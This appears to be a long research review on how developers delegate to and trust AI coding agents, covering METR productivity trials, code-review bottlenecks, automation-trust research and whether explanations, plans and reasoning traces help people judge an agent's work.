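Developers may have read the code and found nothing wrong, or asked the agent to make the corrections, so neither figure shows that they were careless. The 74.1 per cent figure is also uncertain, because the paper gives two different counts of the requests that developers modified. The figure is based on a count of 1,653, but the paper's methods description gives 4,339, which would mean that developers changed most of what they accepted.

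Many projects run automated checks, such as tests, whenever someone proposes a change, which takes the developer almost no effort. Cynthia and colleagues looked at cases in which the same person had assigned the task and accepted the result. Peripheral developers accepted 19.1 per cent of these requests without running any checks and another 20.0 per cent with a failed result. For core developers, the figures were 11.2 and 16.5 per cent. Some projects may have no tests to run, and developers sometimes know that a failure is harmless. Even so, peripheral developers, who have less experience of the project and are probably less able to spot a mistake by reading, made less use of checks that could have caught it.

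Core developers concentrated their agent use on tests and documentation, which made up 42.7 per cent of their accepted requests. Peripheral developers used agents evenly across tests, documentation, bug fixes and new features. The developers who knew a project best were therefore somewhat more selective about what they delegated, which fits appropriate trust better than blanket distrust.

### Did agents save the time people thought they saved?

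Many developers decide whether to delegate by which option seems faster, so their decisions depend on how well they judge the time AI saves. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet believed it had saved them time. METR (2026) puts their average error at 40 percentage points. Outside experts had also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a saving of 39 per cent and machine-learning researchers 38 per cent, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

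People also sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. The same paper describes an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which freelancers did a standard, self-contained task 56 per cent faster with the tool but estimated the gain at only about 35 per cent. Perhaps people notice help on a small, unfamiliar job more easily than they notice delays on a project they know well.

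The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial did not give a clear answer because a growing number of developers refused to take part rather than work without AI.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
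|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference, but the true saving is probably larger than these estimates. METR (2026) found that 30 to 50 per cent of the developers had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also deterred some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

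A reanalysis of the second trial suggests that developers have some idea which tasks AI will speed up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates that AI saved 6 per cent of the time overall, but 12 per cent on tasks that developers had predicted would go much faster with it. If that difference is real, developers can partly rank tasks by how much an agent will help, even if they misjudge the size of the benefit, and a ranking is often what they need to decide which jobs to hand over first.

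METR has since tried a design in which no one has to give up AI. In its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, making it 1.8 times as fast. This difference shows how quickly a developer's experience with AI can go out of date, but the pilot had no group without AI, so it doesn't measure how much time either model saves.

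### Where the saved time goes

Even if an agent saves time for the person who runs it, it may not save the firm any. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted them late or never. After firms adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30 per cent more lines of code and submitted 23 per cent more pull requests. But the number of issues they resolved, which counts work only once it is in use, showed no statistically significant increase. Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent.

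The study attributes the gap to code review. Reviews took longer, contained more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. The limit at these firms was how fast colleagues could check code. Distrust did not stop engineers from producing more of it with agents. The comparison assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar trends, and agents have improved since March. But faster agents would still add to the review queue unless their code also needed less correction.

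The extra comments and revisions also suggest that colleagues were catching problems that the person running the agent had let through. If so, developers who admit to weak checking are leaving some of that work to their reviewers. A developer who skims an agent's code before sending it for review saves time, but may not notice that the reviewer has to spend more.

People can also feel a larger benefit than researchers measure because agents change which jobs they do. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the gain in value were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR attributes the difference to people using AI for jobs that would not have been worth doing by hand.

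Delegating the sales report takes the programmer 78 minutes on average instead of 120, so she feels that she has saved 42 minutes. But if the change was worth only 60 minutes of her time to the shop, she has lost 18.

Even the value estimates may be too high. METR reviewed seven respondents who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The respondents were a convenience sample, and only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part.

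*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, 2026), a review of studies of AI coding assistants, also found that positive effects were more common when researchers relied on people's perceptions than when they used objective measures. According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), self-reports are the most common evidence on developers' productivity. Much of what firms hear about the benefits of agents therefore comes from self-reports, which are less reliable than objective measures.

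### What experience teaches

These findings suggest that developers don't reliably learn how far to trust agents by using them. The developers in METR's first trial worked both with and without AI, on projects they knew well, and recorded their own times. They still wrongly believed afterward that AI had made them faster.

One likely reason is that people confuse effort with time. In the 2026 survey of agent users, 83 per cent said agents had reduced their workload and 72 per cent said tasks took less mental effort. Reducing effort is a good reason to use an agent, but an easier task can still take longer, and less effort does not show that the agent's work is correct.

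Weak checking distorts experience in the same direction, because people count only the failures they notice. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 jobs out of 100. A programmer whose checks catch 16 of the 20 failures would put the agent's success rate at 84 per cent. If her checks catch ten, she would put it at 90 per cent, and if they catch only four, at 96 per cent.

The worse she checks, the more failures she misses, so the agent looks more reliable and she sees less reason to check at all. For the sales report, the 25-minute check stops seeming worthwhile once she believes the agent succeeds more than about 93 per cent of the time. Some missed failures will surface later, but they will correct her belief only if she traces them to the agent.

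People who hold back learn even less from experience. A developer who concluded in early 2025 that she was faster alone may well have been right, but that has probably changed since, and she won't find that out by working by hand. A colleague who believed in 2025 that AI was saving him a fifth of his time may have become roughly right by the end of the year, but only because the tools improved. His trust would still not be calibrated by Benk and Sokol's stricter standard.

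Telling people about measured results might help them estimate their own gains. METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group in its survey, and METR weakly favours the explanation that knowing about the earlier trial made their estimates more accurate. It acknowledges that they may also have overreacted to that trial, or that they may do different work.

A firm could collect better evidence from its own projects. It could have someone re-examine a random sample of the work its developers had accepted, which would show how many failures their checks miss. It could also have people do a random selection of jobs without AI and record how long each one takes. This would be harder to arrange, since METR found that a growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour.

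## When do people rely on automation too little or too much?

Pilots, ships' crews and factory operators had to decide how far to rely on automation decades before programmers did, and some relied on it too much while others relied on it too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the research, describes how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. At some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

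Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation *misuse* and under-reliance *disuse*. They identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse. False alarms often occur because designers forget how rare the danger is. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous, and a warning system flags all 10 along with 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Only about one warning in 50 is then real, so a user who learns to click past them is responding sensibly to a poor warning system.

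### The work that automation leaves to people

Designers often automate a job to remove an unreliable human, but they still need someone to watch the system and take over when it fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that this can leave people with harder work than before. Even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. They also monitor a system poorly once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

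If the agent fails on only one invoice job in 100, a 25-minute check that catches 80 per cent of failures is still worthwhile, because it saves 47 minutes on average. But the programmer would spend about 42 hours checking for each failure that occurred. If her attention slipped and she caught only 40 per cent, the check would take more time than it saved. Rare failures can therefore make a check both necessary and hard for a person to do well. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to watch for unlikely faults, which raises the question of who would notice if the alarm stopped working.

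Parasuraman and Riley write that how well people monitor automation also depends on their workload, how reliable and consistent the system is, and how noticeable its state is. A programmer who runs several agents while doing her own work would therefore be at particular risk of monitoring them poorly. But more trusting people sometimes notice more failures. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4 per cent of automation failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

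Taking over is also difficult. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator needs more skill than usual when something has gone wrong, but has had less practice. Loss of skill can also make delegation look better than it is. If the programmer got so out of practice that the sales report took her 180 minutes by hand instead of 120, delegating it would take 88 minutes instead of 78. Her apparent saving would rise from 42 minutes to 92, although both options would be slower.

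Bainbridge's operators had to watch a process as it ran, but a programmer can read finished code at any time. The half-hour limit on attention therefore matters more for a programmer who watches an agent work than for one who reviews the result in short sessions.

### Trust that matches performance

Lee and See assess trust by three qualities. *Calibration* is how well trust matches actual performance. *Resolution* is how well trust distinguishes between levels of capability. *Specificity* is how closely trust follows the performance of a particular function, or changes in performance over time.

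For example, suppose an agent does three kinds of job equally often. Each has the same costs as the sales report, so each is worth delegating if the agent succeeds more than about 61 per cent of the time. Two programmers, Anna and Ben, estimate its success rates:

| | Documentation | Reports | Database queries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 95% | 80% | 50% | 75% |
| Anna's estimate | 80% | 75% | 70% | 75% |
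| Ben's estimate | 75% | 60% | 30% | 55% |

Anna's estimates are right on average but have poor resolution, because they span only 10 points while the true rates span 45. She delegates all three kinds of job and loses time on the queries. Ben distinguishes the jobs well but puts each rate 20 points too low, so he delegates only the documentation and writes reports himself that he should have delegated. A survey of their overall trust in the agent would make Anna look perfectly calibrated.

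People should judge an agent's reliability separately for each task and update that judgment over time. An agent may write good code but summarize it poorly, so people should trust its code more than its summaries. They should also reassess its reliability when a new model arrives, or when the agent starts to lose track of a long job.

### The same acceptance rate, different results

When a person reviews finished work, four outcomes are possible:

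| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Suppose an agent does 100 sales reports and gets 80 right. Three reviewers each accept 80 of them, but not the same 80:

| Reviewer | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
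| Discerning | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 40 |
| Guessing | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 160 |
| Misled | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 200 |

In the last column, each good report that the reviewer redoes by hand adds two hours, and each faulty report that the reviewer accepts adds eight. The eight hours are the difference between the ten it takes to trace and correct the failure later and the two it would have taken to redo the report immediately.

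Every reviewer's acceptance rate equals the agent's success rate, so all three would look well calibrated in a study that compared only those two figures. A better measure is the share of right answers a reviewer accepts minus the share of wrong answers they accept. The difference is 75 percentage points for the discerning reviewer, zero for the guessing one and −25 for the misled one. For the same reason, the 97 per cent approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests doesn't show whether users were careless, because nobody knows how many requests they should have refused.

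### Losing faith after an error

People can abandon a good system after seeing it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In the first, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done. Some began by making 15 forecasts, some watched the model make 15, some did both and some did neither. Those who saw forecasts also saw the true results. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

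The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five experiments. Their average error was 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in forecasts about business students, and almost twice as large in ranking US states by airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Of those who saw both the model's forecasts and the human ones, 83 per cent had seen the model do better. Even the people in this group tended to choose the model less often than those who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

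It was reasonable for people to lose some confidence in the model, since its forecasts of students' percentile ranks in the first experiment were off by about 23 points on average. But people's forecasts were off by about 27 points, and seeing this hardly affected their confidence in themselves. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.63 among those who had seen both the model's forecasts and human ones. The same groups' average confidence in themselves was 2.70 and 2.66.

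The delegation rule has a similar flaw, because it assumes that work done by hand is always right. Under the rule, delegating the invoices came to 294 minutes, against 120 by hand. But if the programmer made an undetected error in more than about 3.5 per cent of invoice jobs, delegating would be the better option. A firm that records only its agents' mistakes can't tell whether its staff's error rate is above that threshold.

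### Preferring the algorithm

Other experiments found that people prefer algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then let them revise their guess after seeing advice. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound too low. People moved 45 per cent of the way towards it when told it came from an algorithm, and 30 per cent when told it came from other people. Logg and colleagues found the same preference when people predicted song rankings and romantic attraction.

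The two sets of results are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that people in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments who had not seen the model perform also either preferred it to the human forecaster or had no preference. People seem willing to use an algorithm at first but lose confidence in it when they see it make mistakes.

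How much people rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative and on their expertise. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 88 per cent of people chose a model's estimate over another participant's, but only 66 per cent chose it over their own. Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either an algorithm or a person, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary people who had received the algorithm's advice.

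Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* relays another explanation, that Logg and colleagues studied decisions people make for others, while research on aversion studied decisions people make for themselves. That explanation fits poorly because many of Logg and colleagues' participants were choosing how to earn their own bonus. Averages also hide large differences between people. *In Praise of Computation* found that people were about equally divided between favoring a human and favoring an algorithm, and that information about the algorithm did not sway many of them.

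People can prefer algorithms and still rely on them too little. Logg and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had averaged 314 people's guesses. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have adopted its answer outright, but they moved their own guesses only about a third of the way toward it.

If these findings carry over to agents, experienced developers are the people most likely to hold back from using them, because they have seen agents fail, they are experts, and their alternative is to do the work themselves. But the model in the aversion experiments always forecast better than people on average, and an agent may not outperform an experienced developer. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up to the 2015 experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Developers can edit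 an agent's work, which may help explain why they adopted agents so quickly while saying that they distrusted them.

More experience with an AI doesn't necessarily correct people's trust in it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the UK rate their trust in an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. They found no sign that participants' trust became better calibrated as they rated more lesions. The participants did not know the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from.

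The researchers also found that calibration, or how close people's trust ratings were to the AI's actual performance, depended far more on which set of cases people saw than on what they read about the AI beforehand. They took this to mean that people noticed how good the predictions were. But the set of cases explained about 31 per cent of the variation in calibration and only about 6 per cent of the variation in the trust ratings. We would expect this pattern if people gave similar ratings whatever they saw, and so ended up closer to the AI's actual performance on some sets than on others.

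### When a person makes the AI worse

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan (2024), the shortfall was in decision-making, while working together showed more promise on creative tasks.

Combinations of people and AI did well where people outperformed the AI. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, notes that giving people the final decision lowered the results where they were worse than the AI. In one experiment, an AI that was 73 per cent accurate at detecting fake reviews did better alone than when people made the final decision.

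When a person reviews an AI's answers to yes-or-no questions, she raises accuracy only if she overrules more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose she overrules half of the AI's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. If the AI is right 73 per cent of the time, she raises accuracy to about 79 per cent. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, the same rates of overruling lower accuracy to 88 per cent, because she now overrules more right answers than wrong ones.

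Wrongly rejecting an agent's work usually does less harm, because a programmer who rejects good code will probably write something that also works and lose only time. A person working with an AI can also do worse than the AI alone but better than the person alone. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, according to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library, so few if any can have involved agents like today's.

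People and AI can also do better by pooling their answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses, mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems. People and AI make different errors, which tend to cancel out. Pooling separate answers can work even if nobody recognises which are wrong, whereas a reviewer adds accuracy only by recognising the AI's mistakes.

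### From advice to action

Most of these experiments concerned advice, which changes nothing until someone follows it. An agent may delete a file before anyone judges whether it should. The older work on automation is closer to this situation, since autopilots and plant controllers also take actions themselves.

Under-reliance is also harder to detect with agents. In an advice experiment, researchers have the AI's answer in every case, so they can count the correct answers that people rejected. When a programmer keeps a job for herself, someone would have to run the agent on the same job to find out whether it would have succeeded.

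In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) recorded how people choose between doing a task themselves and delegating it. They gave 73 undergraduates 16 tasks on a website for managing posts and user accounts. One group had only the ordinary pages and buttons, a second could also ask an AI agent to do the work, and a third had the same agent and was told to rely on it as much as possible.

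Dizon and colleagues expected students to use the agent less for riskier operations, but found no clear evidence that they did. Students sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task for deleting or reading records, 0.35 for creating them and 0.25 for updating them. Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in use, and the instruction to rely on the agent raised average use only modestly. The researchers suspect that some people are more inclined to trust machines, but they didn't measure trust, so the differences could equally reflect typing speed or curiosity.

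The researchers call the result on risk inconclusive, partly because a count of messages can't distinguish careful use from careless use. The risk was also mild, since the site showed students the result of each successful action and the records belonged to an experiment. In the small study of students using OpenClaw, by contrast, participants strongly preferred to approve an email before it reached a professor. People may respond to an irreversible action only when they expect the result to affect them.

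The agent also saved effort without clearly saving time. Students told to rely on it clicked about 5.7 times per task and took 47 seconds on average, while students without an agent clicked 10 times and took 48 seconds. Developers in METR's first trial may have mistaken a similar saving in effort for a saving in time.

### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Benk and Sokol criticized calibrated trust as a general aim in October 2026. They imagine a hiker in fog, with a storm approaching, who asks an AI which of two paths is shorter. The AI answers correctly and the hiker takes that path, but it has no shelter. The hiker slips on the wet ground and is injured. The hiker was justified in trusting the answer but asked the wrong question. Waiting or turning back might have been better than taking either path.

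Some researchers argue that calibration requires a correct answer to compare the AI's output with, a fixed set of options and a stable goal. Many real decisions lack all three. Delegating is also just one way to handle uncertainty. People can instead follow a rule, keep to a routine or proceed in small steps, and an AI could help them choose among these strategies or work out what they want.

Benk and Sokol dispute the assumption that goals and the value of each outcome are known. They argue that a stricter definition of appropriate reliance, based on the mathematics of decision-making, would not resolve their objection because it relies on the same assumption.

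Defenders of calibrated trust can also reply that the alternatives depend on it. For example, how small a programmer's steps should be depends on how often the agent goes wrong. Open-ended jobs also contain well-defined parts. Once a shop decides how to tax bundled goods, the agent's code either applies the rule or doesn't. Much of the work people now delegate to coding agents is well defined in this way.

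Their point about stable goals is harder to answer, because an agent can change what its user wants. If the agent proposes a tax rule that happens to be easy to program and the programmer adopts it, the agent's code will meet her requirements and her trust will look well calibrated. She could guard against this by writing down what she wants before she sees the proposal, if she already knows what that is.

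## Do explanations, plans and visible reasoning lead to appropriate trust?

People can match their trust to an agent's performance only if they can tell how well it performed. Making its work more legible therefore seems an obvious remedy, and a clearer view of what agents do was one of the improvements developers asked for in the 2026 survey. Legibility takes several forms, however. The programmer at the online shop might see:

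- an explanation of the result, such as why the agent rounds tax on each item and not on the whole order;
- a plan, which lists the steps the agent intends to take before it starts;
- a reasoning trace, which is the text a model produces on the way to its answer, sometimes with a record of the tools it used;
- a list of changes, showing every line of code the agent added or removed;
- sources, such as a link to the tax authority's rule on rounding;
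- stated confidence, such as "90 per cent sure";
- a record of past performance, such as how many of the agent's last 50 tax changes needed correction.

The list of changes is the work itself, whereas an explanation gives her reasons to accept that work. The agent's past record helps her decide whether to give it tax changes at all, but not whether today's change is right.

### More trust or better judgement?

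Explanations, plans and visible reasoning could each make the programmer more willing to accept the agent's work. Her trust becomes more appropriate only if they widen the *acceptance gap*, which is the share of right results she accepts minus the share of wrong results she accepts.

Suppose an agent writes 100 sales reports and gets 80 right. As before, each good report she rejects wastes two hours, and each faulty one she accepts wastes eight. The developer tries two ways to make the agent's work easier to understand: a fluent summary that makes every report look sounder, and a display that makes errors stand out.

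| | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Acceptance gap | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | 64 of 80 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 30 points | 112 |
| With fluent summary | 76 of 80 (95%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 30 points | 112 |
| With revealing display | 76 of 80 (95%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 75 points | 40 |

The summary raises both acceptance rates by 15 points and saves no time. But a firm that counted only accepted reports would prefer it to the display, because acceptances rise from 74 to 89 with the summary and only to 80 with the display.

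More trust can help even if the programmer's judgement does not improve. If the agent got 95 reports right, the same 15-point rise would save about 22 hours, because she had been rejecting so much good work. For invoices, where a missed failure uses up about 98 more hours than redoing the job, the same rise would lose 45 hours. Whether more trust helps therefore depends on the agent and the stakes, and the summary contains no information about either.

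### Explanations that persuade

In the many early experiments that seemed to show that explanations improve people's decisions, the AI was usually more accurate than the people. Anything that made them accept more of its answers would therefore have improved their results. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) removed the AI's advantage by using questions on which it was about as accurate as people were. Its 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test.

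Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the AI's answer for the reviews, and was a short written argument for the logic questions. The researchers condensed the arguments for correct answers from a textbook, and one researcher wrote equally confident arguments for the wrong answers.

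People helped by the AI did better on all three tasks than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not measurably improve their results. On beer reviews, people were right 89 per cent of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw highlighted words. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as the fluent summary does in the example. These opposite effects largely cancel out in the average.

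Book reviews were an exception, where explanations raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and that they relied on it less after seeing a few.

Participants were more likely to find the AI's assistance useful when it came with explanations, but the explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy on any of the three tasks. In judging beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw the best explanations, which a person had selected or written, found the assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The figures were 65 and 49 per cent for books, and 63 and 45 per cent for logic questions. A company that judged its explanations by asking users whether they helped would therefore overrate them.

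### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations can also reduce over-reliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. The mazes were small, medium or large. Some people saw only the exit the AI suggested, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

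Highlighting the route made no clear difference on small or medium mazes. On large ones, people accepted fewer wrong answers and got more mazes right overall when the route was highlighted. Writing the same route out as "left, up, right, up" did not help, even on large mazes.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by the effort that checking takes. People can solve a small maze about as easily as they can follow a highlighted route, so the route saves them little effort. A large maze takes much longer to solve, but the highlighted route is still fairly easy to follow. Written directions contain the same information, but people have to trace them step by step.

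Two further experiments support this account. In one, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent, as expected if they weigh the effort of checking against what they could lose. In the other, the researchers turned the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The group was very small and the display almost gave the answer away, but the result suggests that people don't follow an AI once they can see that it is wrong.

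The delegation rule gives the same result for code. Suppose the agent gets the sales report right 95 per cent of the time, and a check that catches 80 per cent of failures saves the programmer about 19 minutes on average, before counting the time the check takes. If the check takes 25 minutes, she does better to skip it, and she accepts every faulty report. An explanation that takes as long to verify as the code would not change this. If a better display cut the check to five minutes, she would do it and catch 80 per cent of the failures. Her opinion of the agent is the same in both cases, so she accepted the faulty reports because checking took too long, even though it looked like excessive trust.

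The effort needed to check the AI's answers can largely explain why the two sets of results differ. To check an answer about a beer review with highlighted passages, people had to read the rest of the review, which was the whole task. To check an argument for an answer to a logic question, they had to work through the question. The explanations saved them little of this effort, so they had little reason to use them to check the AI's answers. On book reviews, the AI's mistakes were easy to spot even without explanations.

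The effort of checking may account for explanations that fail to help, but it does not account for Bansal and colleagues' finding that some did harm. Those explanations were probably more persuasive. Highlighted praise or a tidy argument gives people a reason to agree, while directions through a maze do not. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also tried to keep trust out of their experiment, for example by calling the AI's answers "suggestions" and not saying how accurate it was. And when an answer was wrong, their explanations always contained a visible error. But an agent that misunderstands a tax rule can explain its code clearly and consistently without revealing the mistake.

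### Plans that look fine

Checking an agent's plan is appealing because the plan is short and the agent hasn't acted on it yet. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge plans. In a simulation, 248 people supervised an agent on six everyday jobs, such as paying a credit card bill, booking a flight and setting an alarm. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three had flaws. Participants reported whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

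Judging by the published scores, people who could not edit the plans trusted about 87 per cent of both the sound plans and the flawed ones, so their acceptance gap was close to zero. One participant admitted mostly leaving the plans alone because "they looked fine".

Some of this misplaced trust was understandable, because the agent could sometimes succeed with a flawed plan. A plan counted as flawed if it left out or garbled any necessary detail. The agent completed the credit card job correctly in 78 per cent of fully automatic runs despite a flawed plan, so people who trusted that plan were usually right about the outcome.

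The currency job is clearer evidence that plans can mislead. It required two exchanges, and the plan put both in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step. When people could not edit the plan, the agent missed an exchange every time, and at least 80 per cent of them trusted it. The instructions had covered the one-action rule, but someone who checked only whether the plan made sense would have seen both exchanges and nothing obviously wrong.

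A good plan does not guarantee a good result either. The agent still got about a third of the jobs with a high-quality plan wrong. When asked to arrange a trip to Japan, it usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Only 6 per cent of fully automatic runs of that task succeeded, compared with 23 per cent of runs in which people approved each step.

He et al. varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they approved each step. Neither made trust better calibrated. Editing slightly improved the currency plan but made the sound plans worse on average, and taking part in either stage added to people's workload. Because every participant saw a plan, the experiment can't show whether seeing one is better than seeing none.

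The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model. Newer agents plan much better, but their remaining flaws may be harder to see. People may also judge plans for their own work more carefully than these paid participants did. Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than they rejected permission requests, although nobody knows whether the plans they rejected were the bad ones.

### What three physicians preferred

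The most favourable figures for visible reasoning come from medicine. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, had three physicians assess AI answers to 315 cases with medical images, taken mainly from examinations and textbooks. The answers came from OpenAI's o3 using tools such as literature search and image analysis, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o.

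| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that physicians trusted | 23.9% (49 of about 205) | 27.4% (67 of about 245) |
| Right answers that physicians did not trust | 4.6% (5 of about 110) | 52.9% (37 of about 70) |
| Acceptance gap | 72 points | 20 points |

The difference in over-reliance is small enough to be due to chance. Nearly all the apparent improvement comes from the right answers, and much of that may result from how the researchers defined trust. Physicians ranked the three models' answers to each case, and an answer counted as trusted only if they ranked it first.

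Only the model ranked first counted as trusted, so when two models gave the right answer, at least one of them counted as distrusted. The physicians ranked the tool-using model first in all but five of the cases it got right, so the model without tools could rarely come first in those cases, however good its answer. If both models were right in 37 cases and the physicians slightly preferred the one with tools each time, that alone would produce the 52.9 per cent. The ranking also distorts the measure of over-reliance. When all three answers were wrong, one still had to come first, so a physician who would have used none of them counted as trusting one.

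Yan and colleagues also did not isolate the effect of seeing the process. They assigned cases to physicians at random, but the model that showed its tool use was also more accurate. It was right in 35 per cent of cases, against 22 per cent for the model without tools. In their example, a patient with a racing heart also had poorly controlled asthma. The model without tools recommended adenosine, the usual treatment. The model with tools looked up a guideline, found that adenosine is dangerous for people with asthma and recommended a different drug. A physician who preferred that answer may have valued the visible guideline or the safer drug. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give physicians identical answers and show the steps to only some of them.

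The physicians also compared pairs of reasoning traces. They preferred the tool-using model's trace in 265 cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines. But that model gave only about 110 right answers in total, so at least about 155 of the traces they preferred led to a wrong answer. The better of two traces can still be wrong, but even so, good-looking reasoning was a poor sign of a correct answer. When physicians rejected a trace, the most common reasons were that the model went round in circles or misapplied the evidence it had found.

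### Confidence, sources and warnings

An AI's stated confidence can show people which of its answers to check. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the AI got 8 of the 50 reviews in each set wrong, and 7 of those errors were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident, so someone who reread only those 25 would have come across nearly all the errors. The researchers first had to correct the model's confidence scores, which did not match its accuracy.

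It is less certain whether people use the AI's confidence this well. Every participant who saw the AI's answers also saw its confidence, so the experiment can't show what effect the scores had. The researchers also tried explaining both possible answers, but only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with it less often on those reviews, as they should have, but they still had to find the right answer, and their accuracy did not rise significantly.

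Sources help only if people can open them and compare them with the claim. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a chatbot's claim or recommendation. The chatbots appealed to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9 per cent of these answers, but only 1.33 per cent contained a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because the software that detected these appeals was often wrong and exporting the conversations may have removed some links. Still, the chatbots often claimed support without giving users a source to inspect.

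Users asked for evidence or disputed the chatbot's answer in 28.7 per cent of the exchanges. Most kinds of chatbot wording were associated with slightly more requests for evidence and slightly more disputes. Only expressions of uncertainty clearly favoured requests over disputes, by just 6 per cent. The user's task and the stage of the conversation predicted the user's reply better than the chatbot's wording did, but still not well.

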